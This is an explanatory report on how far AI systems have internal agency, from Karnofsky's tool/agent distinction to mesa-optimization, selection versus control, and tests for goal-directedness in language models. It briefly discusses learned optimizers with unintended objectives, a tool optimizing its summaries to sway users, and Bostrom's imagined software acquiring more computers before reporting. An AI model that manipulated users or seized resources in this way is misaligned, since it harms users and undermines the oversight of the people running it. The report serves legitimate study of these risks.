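# Degrees of Internal Agency in AI Systems, from Conditional Computation to Open-Ended Learned Search

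## Internal choices and the difference between tools and agents

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and only a little on rules a programmer wrote. Many networks do not treat every input alike. They may give some parts of an input more weight than others. Some use *conditional computation*, which means that only a fraction of the network runs on any one input, or that the computation stops early when the input is easy. A program wrapped around the network may also perform *run-time search* by generating several candidate answers, scoring them and keeping only the best.

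Engineers describe these operations as choices when they say that a network "attends" to a word, "routes" it to an expert, or "decides" to halt. People who worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals use the same language for something more consequential, an agent choosing what to do in the world. The two uses may not have much in common. An exchange about route-planning software that began in 2011 raised this problem early, but readers need a few terms to follow it.

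### Basic vocabulary

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that strengthen, weaken or shift the signals passing through it. A large language model has billions of them. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output while the parameters stay fixed. For example, an image classifier takes in pixels, performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

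Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass gives a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far is "The train leaves at", the model might give 0.4 to "noon", 0.3 to "six" and spread the rest over thousands of others. A few lines of ordinary code then pick a token, append it to the text and start the next pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes.

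A *policy* is a rule that gives an output or action for each situation, often as a probability distribution. The next-token probabilities are a policy, with the text so far as the situation. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is also a policy, so having a policy doesn't imply thought or intention.

*Training time* is the period when a training procedure adjusts a system's parameters. *Run time* is the period afterwards, when people use the finished system and its parameters normally don't change. Something that looks like a choice at run time can therefore be the fixed result of a selection made months earlier, during training.

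*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. The system produces an action and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike supervised learning, which compares each output with a known correct answer, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply one. An "action" is any output at a decision point that can affect the reward, such as a chess move, a token or, formally, a signal inside the network that switches off its last ten layers.

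### Compute, then display or execute

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, meaning a score over possible outcomes, and to reshape the world so as to raise it. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent, when nearly all existing software worked as a tool. He defined the two by their underlying instructions:

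- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximize a parameter P, given an existing data set D, and (2) summarizes that calculation for the user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, which other actions score well on P.
- An agent (1) calculates which action A would maximize P, given D, and (2) executes A.

The first step is the same for a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, by which he meant the whole software package, including the map on the screen. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If it finds routes of 27, 31 and 40 minutes, it shows the 27-minute route. If a driver who dislikes toll roads changes a setting, the scores change and the 31-minute route comes up instead. A car that ran the same calculation and then drove the chosen route by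 itself would be an agent by these definitions.

Search alone did not make a program an agent, and this is even clearer in the pseudocode that Karnofsky had sent a year earlier to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The imagined program, which appears in an edited record of their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), first builds a utility function from the user's request. It then loops over every possible action, predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, scores the outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far. The last line reports the best action. The earlier lines select among alternatives by an explicit criterion (a score by which a program compares candidates), and someone could turn the tool into an agent by changing "report" to "execute" in the last line.

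Karnofsky also wrote that Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximize, which seems to conflict with a first step that maximizes P. The sensible reading is that the maximizing covers only one list of routes for one query. No part of the program raises the score by other means, such as misleading the driver. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but he thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

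Karnofsky later put much less weight on the distinction. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled thinking it was a likely reason why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks, but he gave up that guess as he got to know the field. His longer personal account from the same year, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds a technical reason: reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning makes it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. Both points concern what people can practically build and do not invalidate the definitions.

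### Choices inside the calculation

The definitions describe step one only by its input, the data, and its output, the best action. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn objected that this leaves out what happens inside the step. He pointed out that almost every AI system includes sub-functions with "maximize X" as their explicit goal. He proposed a test for anyone designing a supposedly safe question-answerer. The designer would give it a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem in computer science), and then explain what guarantees that the work of answering has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought the test was reasonable for someone worried that their system was unsafe, but he did not see why his own program needed it, since its data and its list of possible actions were both fixed.

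Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute challenged the loop itself in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), observing that no real route planner checks every route. He would start with A*, a standard search method that estimates the distance still to go from each junction and extends the most promising partial route first, so most routes are never considered. If that proved too slow, he would use a weighted version, which relies more heavily on the estimate and guarantees only that the result lies within a known factor of the best. With a factor of 1.2 and a best route of 27 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 32.4 minutes, so the driver in the example might see the 31-minute route without any change to the toll setting. The route shown depends on both the score and the order in which the program examined the options.

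That ordering is a kind of choice, and it happens before anything reaches the user. Yudkowsky found another choice in the display step. The full explanation of why a chess program recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. A usable summary has to leave out almost all of it, so something must select among possible explanations. If the program selects them by their effect on the user's beliefs, or by how well things turn out after the user acts, then the tool's second step includes optimization aimed at a person. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the two-step picture, though it applies only to systems that model their users, which a map display hardly does.

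An older remark by Yudkowsky supports the same view. In a passage in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument with readers' comments, he claims that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and select one answer from all possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software already runs powerful optimization in tool mode. They may have been arguing about different things, since a program can direct its own calculation in elaborate ways and still only display the result.

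### Gwern's actions internal to a computation

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, built an argument about performance on the idea that thinking involves decisions. He gives two reasons for expecting agents to displace tools. The first is economic and doesn't challenge Karnofsky's distinction between the two. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of those decisions, so firms have a motive to remove the supervisor.

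The second reason concerns intelligence. Data points differ in how much they teach, and questions differ in how much work they need. Gwern argues that learning and inference become much more efficient when an algorithm "can choose how to compute on what data with which actions". He sorts such choices by level. Some occur during training, for instance which examples to learn from next and how large an adjustment to make. Others concern which new data to request or how to design the network, and the outermost level is ordinary action in an environment. The innermost level he calls "actions internal to a computation", and it takes in these mechanisms among others:

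- attention, which concentrates the computation on some parts of the input;
- adaptive computation, which varies how long the network keeps working on a problem;
- mixture-of-experts designs, which consult some sub-networks and leave others idle;
- beam search, which keeps several partly written outputs in play before settling on one;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves or words for the sake of an overall result, such as winning a game.

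His criteria are broad. He counts an LSTM's gates, which control what this older kind of network keeps in or discards from its memory, as attention. He also says that a numerical equation solver that reruns a network until the answer is accurate enough "can be considered a kind of agent".

His evidence is that internal choices improve performance. Networks with attention classify images better than networks without it, and networks that vary their computing time reach a given accuracy sooner. In statistics, a trial whose results are checked as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. He also cites a result from queueing theory. When each arrival joins one of n queues at random, the longest expected delay grows roughly as log n / log log n, but it grows only as log log n when each arrival joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues. Nearly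 all the gain comes from having a second queue to choose from, and a third adds little.

But the rule that produces this improvement is a single comparison of two numbers, which nobody would call an agent. Similarly, the gains in accuracy and savings in computation in the rest of the evidence show that letting a computation vary with its input is useful, but not whether that variation amounts to agency.

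Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can always match the best tool and will beat it wherever acting helps. The agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploring. With those provisos the reasoning holds, because an agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. This is equally true whether the extra options are actions in the world or settings of a switch inside the network, so the proof does not distinguish between them.

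### One sense of "action" or several

In the formal vocabulary of reinforcement learning, every mechanism on the list can count as an action, because each has a point where the computation could go more than one way and each can affect some reward. But what happens at that point seems rather different from one mechanism to another, and using the word "choose" for all of them hides the differences. Attention computes a set of weights by fixed arithmetic, without comparing alternative sets. Beam search keeps several candidates and compares them using a score that a programmer chose. Tree search, at least in games, also works out what would follow from each move.

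One simple answer is that every internal choice involves some degree of agency. This fits Gwern's view that it is "actions all the way down," with no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that a system may come to model and control. It also avoids having to divide a continuum. But then even a printed troubleshooting guide has some agency, because it has branch points. One reader commenting on *Tools want to become agents* said that such a guide was not an agent, and neither was a robot vacuum cleaner or an air conditioner that responds to whether anyone is in the room. Another considered driverless cars clearly agents, and a third said the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle. If all of these have some degree of agency, we still need to know what that degree measures.

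The other simple answer is that internal choices are not agency until the system acts outside itself. This is close to Karnofsky's view, and an engineer can often check it by looking at what the program's outputs connect to. The difficulty is deciding what counts as outside. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. A fuel controller that calculates the best mixture and then applies it exactly fits the two-step definition of an agent. Google Maps poses the opposite problem. It only shows routes on a screen, but drivers follow them and change the traffic, while Google, Gwern supposes, measures how people use the product and adjusts it to attract more use. He calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent". His system includes the company's experiments and the drivers' responses, whereas Karnofsky's stops at the screen,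 so part of their disagreement is over where the system ends.

A program can also act on the outside world during step one, while it is still working out its answer. In a passage that Gwern quotes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution, including what data to gather and how to use its computing resources, and arrives at a plan that begins with acquiring more computers. If the software carries out that plan, it has acted on the world before reporting anything. Karnofsky addressed a milder version of this worry by proposing to keep the data set fixed, allow at most a few predetermined and safe ways of collecting more, and have the program report any further collection as a suggestion. With that design, the second answer holds as long as the program has no other way to act during step one.

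## What counts as optimization: search, feedback control and learned responses

Karnofsky's definitions require a program to find the action that scores best, but don't specify how. The program might compare many candidates, start somewhere and correct its errors as they appear, or repeat an answer that someone worked out long before. Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as *optimization*. Five simple cases illustrate the disagreement: a bottle cap, a thermostat, a guided missile, a chess program, and a table that lists a perfect move for every position in a game.

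### Searching by an internal objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the narrowest definition. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, where the system itself explicitly represents that function. An objective function assigns a score to every candidate. Planning programs meet this definition, and so do the procedures that train neural networks, because they search through possible parameter settings.

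Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers are similar, with the training procedure as the designer. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren’t Optimisers*. Filan credits Abram Demski with much of it and regards agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

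A training procedure may find a network that itself searches among candidates using an internal criterion. Such a network is a *learned optimizer*, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimizer*. The term refers to the whole trained network and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it. The training procedure chooses among networks by a score called the *base objective*, and the network compares its own candidates by a score called the *mesa-objective*. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, which only needs to have produced good results during training. In the paper's terms, a system's *behavioural objective* is whatever it appears from outside to pursue. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, if only to behave exactly like a bottle cap, so having one tells us very little about a system.

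Evan Hubinger defended the focus on internal structure in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose engineers train a network on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may get lost, go to the exit as the engineers wanted, or navigate expertly to the arrow and stop there. The engineers could not have predicted which from its behaviour in training, because the exit and the arrow were always in the same place. They also could not have determined from that behaviour whether the network was searching or following learned rules of thumb. Hubinger concludes that one has to ask which internal structures the training procedure favours.

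His interviewer, Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers can say little about what happens inside a network. The 2019 paper concedes much of this, noting that it would be hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer without a general, precise definition of the term and better ways to inspect networks. Researchers have since looked for search inside particular networks, but nobody has checked most systems for the internal search that the definition requires.

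### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition covers only *selection*, one of two things that people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option in its search space and get direct feedback on how good that option is. Trying one option doesn't change the value of the others, and only the final output matters. His example is simulated annealing, which builds and scores many candidates in turn before returning a single result.

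The other kind of optimization is *control*, or steering along a single path. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors, adjusts its course and reads them again. It can't fly a second route and compare the two, and each adjustment affects which later adjustments are possible. To judge how well it optimizes, an observer has to imagine paths it did not take, which complicates measuring optimization in bits. The observer may also have to infer the objective.

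In Demski's examples, the bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no way to act on what they would detect, while a thermostat has both, along with a rule for correcting errors. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment, though no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may also keep a simple model of the world to track its target, but it can steer by a formula, such as turning at three times the rate at which the target's bearing changes. If the bearing changes by 2 degrees per second, the missile turns at 6 degrees per second without comparing possible turns. (Demski isn't sure how real missiles work.) A chess program is a controller because it has to win one particular game and every move counts, but it contains a selection process that examines many moves before the program makes one.

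Of these examples, only the chess program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. The missile has an objective, a model of the world and a way of using the model to achieve the objective, but it lacks a goal in the paper's sense because it doesn't search. Demski objects that systems become "agent-like" at some point before they begin to search. He thinks a powerful controller might be severely misaligned, although it would not become so by explicitly planning to deceive anyone.

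One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Selection vs Control* that, given a very unfamiliar input, a search will still select something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. That would be a good reason to single out search, but the author had fairly low confidence in it and accepted that behaviour is what ultimately causes harm. The group had been unable to find a purely behavioural definition. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives it identifies as a risk.

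Another comment in the exchange suggests that complicated tasks will require search anyway. Formulas may be enough to hit a target, but probably not to choose a good target in an area and evade countermeasures on the way. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, may count against this view because they do well without any search built into their design, but the commenter could only guess whether they had learned to search internally. Demski pointed out that missile-like controllers might also survive precautions against learned search. A technique that penalizes heavy internal computation could remove a search but leave a formula that needs little computation.

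He never found a sharp boundary between selection and control. The quality of the feedback doesn't distinguish them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and game-playing programs search with only approximate scores. Search also involves control. Every evaluation takes computing time, so an efficient search, such as A*, must choose well which option to examine next. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system.

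### Optimization as robust behaviour

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization without reference to internal structure. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. The definition applies to a whole physical system, such as a team of builders together with their materials and the site, and doesn't require any one part to be "doing" the optimizing. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it and still finish the house.

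Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly reduces (x² − 2)² by subtracting 0.001 times the slope, which is 4x(x² − 2). From an initial guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the program continues towards 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 1.9 mid-run, the slope becomes about 12.2, the next estimate is 1.888, and the program returns to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after interference like this. The basin of attraction, meaning the set of estimates from which the program reaches the answer, is smaller than Flint says, since he includes every number the computer can represent. An estimate changed to −1 ends up at −1.414, and one changed to 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then moves further away with every step.

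The bottle cap also fails this test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A drop that gets out also has no tendency to return. Flint also excludes a network that recognizes faces in a single forward pass. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, as does a tree, because it keeps growing after losing a branch.

*Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki, lists cases like the ball as a difficulty, because most interest in optimization comes from results that are unusual or impressive. Flint would reply that optimization comes in degrees. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of interference than the ball alone. The robot also makes the system *retargetable*, which means that a microscopic change can give it a different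 target. For example, altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley instead.

A commenter on *Selection vs Control* described a program that poses a problem for both the structural and behavioural approaches. It minimizes a function by differentiating it and solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The program finds the minimum without comparing candidates or improving an initial guess.

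### Solving each case or learning the answers

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when the computation happens. *Direct optimization* computes a good response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it explores the moves available from the current position. *Amortized optimization* uses many solved cases to learn a function that maps problems to solutions, and afterwards just applies that function. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over all the later uses, each of which takes little.

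In symbols, adapting a reader's simplification of his notation:

- direct: g(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y), the response y with the lowest loss L (a score for how bad it is) for the input x;
- amortized: g(x) = f(x; φ), where training has already chosen the parameters φ to minimize the average loss over a set of solved examples.

A direct system repeats the minimization for every input, whereas an amortized system did its minimizing over φ during training and now only evaluates f. In an example from a commenter on Millidge's essay, both use the same criterion, a *reward model*, which is a network that scores a language model's answers. Engineers can have the language model write 16 answers to each question and show only the highest-scoring one, or they can train the language model against those scores until its first answer is usually good.

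Most contemporary machine learning is amortized, according to Millidge, but direct and amortized optimization often work together. In the Go program AlphaGo, a learned network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a tree search builds on those suggestions. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by another writer, therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum. One reader of the summary remarked that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. However, a mesa-optimizer acquires its search through training, whereas programmers wrote AlphaGo's tree search.

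Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour a network that optimizes at run time. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can supply P units of optimization. Producing a network that applies x units at run time takes f(x) of those units. The remaining P − f(x) units are split across the N situations, so each situation benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x units. For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 20x. If training uses all 1,000 units to produce run-time search, each situation gets 50 units, however many situations there are. Without run-time search, each gets 100 units if there are 10 situations, but only 10 units if there are 100.

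The paper calls this a toy model, and the advantage of search in it depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. If they share structure, one learned response can serve many of them and the advantage shrinks.

Millidge concludes that amortized systems are likely to be much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized system can go only as far as its learned function generalizes, so its behaviour should stay fairly close to its training examples. Designers can influence that behaviour through the training data as well as the reward.

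Several readers disputed this. One objected that everything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't make it benign. Another pointed out that an agent which gathers its own training data may come across the same harmful solutions a direct optimizer would find, and learn to reproduce them. In that case the safety comes from the data and not from amortization. Millidge himself raises a further difficulty. For some problems, the best learned function may itself run a search. An apparently amortized system would then contain a direct optimizer, and people would overestimate its safety.

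Millidge thought that a powerful search would be "quite challenging" to implement within one forward pass of the networks of the time, though he allowed that larger or different networks might change his assessment. Search usually needs repetition and branching, but a 60-layer network runs through 60 layers however hard the question is, and it can't go back to try another branch. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture direct optimization requires. The limit also applies only to a single pass. A language model reads its own earlier tokens on later passes, so a search could extend across many of them, particularly if the model has a scratch-pad to write on. Reasoning models now have one, since they write long working before they answer.

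### The same moves from a search and a table

Two programs can play perfect tic-tac-toe with identical moves and still differ in whether they count as optimizers under some definitions. One program searches to the end of the game before every move, while the other looks up its move in a table that an earlier search filled in. Only the searching program is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and they state that a model which independently learns the correct output for every input will never be one. Under Flint's definition, the two programs seem to be equals because each, taken together with the board and the opponent, reaches a win or a draw from any position that it hasn't already lost, even if someone rearranges the pieces during the game.

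The table below applies each definition to all five cases, including some that its author did not discuss.

| Case | Optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues? | Selection or control (Demski)? | Optimizing system for Flint? | Direct or amortized (Millidge)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Hardly either | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes, with the room | Neither, strictly: a designer fixed the response |
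| Missile that steers by formula | No | Control | Yes, with its target | Neither, strictly: a designer fixed the response |
| Chess program | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Yes, with the board and opponent | Direct, often with amortized parts |
| Table of perfect moves | No | Control; any selection happened earlier | Yes, with the board and opponent | An extreme form of amortized |

The searching program is much easier to retarget than the table. To make it try to lose, a programmer only has to reverse the sign of its score, while almost all of the table's entries would need to be replaced. Flint's framework can capture this difference, even though his basic definition of optimization doesn't depend on search.

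Other systems search without being optimizing systems. A route planner with a map of the wrong city still compares routes and picks the one that scores best, so it is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but a car that follows its directions has no tendency to reach the destination. Demski describes this as the difference between map and territory. A selection process finds the best option according to its model, but how good that option is depends on the world.

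### Five questions about any internal choice

These disagreements involve several facts that can vary separately. This report combines them into the following five questions, which none of the writers above proposes as a set.

1. *Alternatives*: does the process compare alternatives at run time? The searching program does and the table doesn't, though they make the same moves.
2. *Criterion*: by what score does it compare them, and who or what set that score? A programmer may have written it, or training may have produced it. In the maze, a network that searches might be scoring its routes by the exit or by the arrow.
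3. *Object*: what do the alternatives stand for? They could be activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers), pieces of text, or predicted states of the world. The wrong map matters because the planner's routes are supposed to stand for real roads.
4. *Range*: can the process extend its own range? A chess program that searches more deeply still considers only legal moves. Bostrom's imagined software enlarges what it is able to consider when it acquires more computers.
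5. *Reach*: does the result affect anything outside the computation? A thermostat warms a real room, while a chess program may only show a move on a screen.

A thermostat acts on its surroundings without comparing alternatives, whereas a chess program that only displays its recommendations compares millions of alternatives but has almost no direct effect on its surroundings. Anyone placing both on a single scale from tool to agent has to decide how much strength in one of these abilities makes up for a lack of the other. They must also allow for the possibility that agency requires more than optimization.

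## Tests for whether a system is an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates agency from an optimal result with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody would call it an agent. On the paper's account, an agent produces a particular output because of what that output will bring about. If the pipe were wider, an agent that wanted to block it would do something else, while the rock would stay the same size. Optimization can also occur without obvious agency. The short program that converges on the square root of 2 is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, yet few people would say it acts for reasons.

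### The intentional stance and the agent-device comparison

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated agency as a matter of which explanation of a system's behaviour works. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts the behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* attributes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will act rationally on them. For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

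*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A thrown stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper replaces Dennett's game-playing computer with AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The intentional stance therefore suits this network, even though it doesn't compare moves at run time and so is not an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

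Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and tries to predict each move in two ways. The *device* model makes the next move depend only on the last move and the kind of cell in front. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different deterministic devices. The *agent* model supposes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a best route, with some rate of error. If the observer starts out giving the two models equal chances, Bayes' rule gives

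P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent model gave to the moves that the triangle actually made, and D is the probability that the device model gave to them.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent model. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A roundabout route to the blue balloon also counted as agency, although it took 66 steps instead of 36, because a simple device would hardly ever have reached that balloon. Neither model predicted random moves well, but the device model was more probable, at 0.92.

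In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent model that allowed for changes of goal predicted this path far better than the device model, but one with a single fixed goal predicted it far worse. Whether the path counts as an agent's or a device's therefore depends on which agent models the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative.

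Kenton and colleagues have two objections. In a very simple setting, such as a single yes-or-no decision, a direct description of the behaviour is already so short that no goal could give a shorter one. The comparison is also based only on what the system did, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

### Changing what actions do

They propose instead to experiment on the system. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and calls the property "functional agency" to distinguish it from conscious experience.

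In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The test has three steps:

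1. Change how an action leads to its result, in a way that the mouse can learn about over repeated trials. If the cheese is now on the right with probability only 0.1, the figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.
2. Cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. If the mouse now ignores changes in where the cheese is, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.
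3. Find out which consequence matters. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice. Its position was only a means, and the cheese was the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must choose optimally in every situation, and experimenters must be able to make every change the procedure requires. Real systems won't fully satisfy either condition.

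A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a policy produced by reinforcement learning usually fails once training is over, but its training process passes. Of the two tic-tac-toe programs, only the one that searches would change its moves if someone entered a new rule for winning, so only that one passes.

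A policy with fixed parameters can still pass if its inputs describe the change. A language model given the sentence "the two buttons now do each other's jobs" may well press the other button without any change to its parameters. Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy won't "in general" be an agent, which allows for such cases.

### A score for goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction and proposes a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better an observer could predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

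This requires a prediction for agents of every level of skill. Among all the policies that achieve a goal equally well, they take the one that is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy gives each action d in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β × U(d, s)). Here U is the *utility*, or how well the action is expected to serve the goal, and β is a number that represents skill. The score is then

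max over β of E[log π(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π is the predicted policy, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives the correct direction a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against log 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Always running away from the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident, and it would also score 0.69 because β can be negative.

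MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top edge. Scores fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. Scores for the best policy also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high if the algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted it better than the one they had set.

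The score depends on which variables the observer measures. If the observer allows a wide enough range of goals, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because the goal of doing exactly what it did always fits. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer doesn't measure the variables that a system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low.

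### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A low score might also mean that a system is trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's result with the best result that its own abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

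For instance, suppose random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, and a model could reach 17.5 cm by making full use of its abilities. If its towers actually average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A less capable model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

They used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. There were four tasks:

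- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible;
- plan those two towers and also build them, while the program replaced 20 per cent of actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They also tested each skill separately, such as estimating one block's height, and used the results to run 10,000 simulations of how well a model could have done.

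Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the first and last tasks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Context length did not explain the drop in measurements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers on the first task, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

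The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained these models to be brief and finish quickly, so a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal well. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, and the eight models it tested are now well behind the best available.

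### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their objections adapt the example of a mouse seeking cheese, which MacDermott and colleagues use to explain their measure of goal-directedness. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. A defender of the measure can accept this, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. They present the score as a measure of evidence, so a zero doesn't show that the goal is absent.

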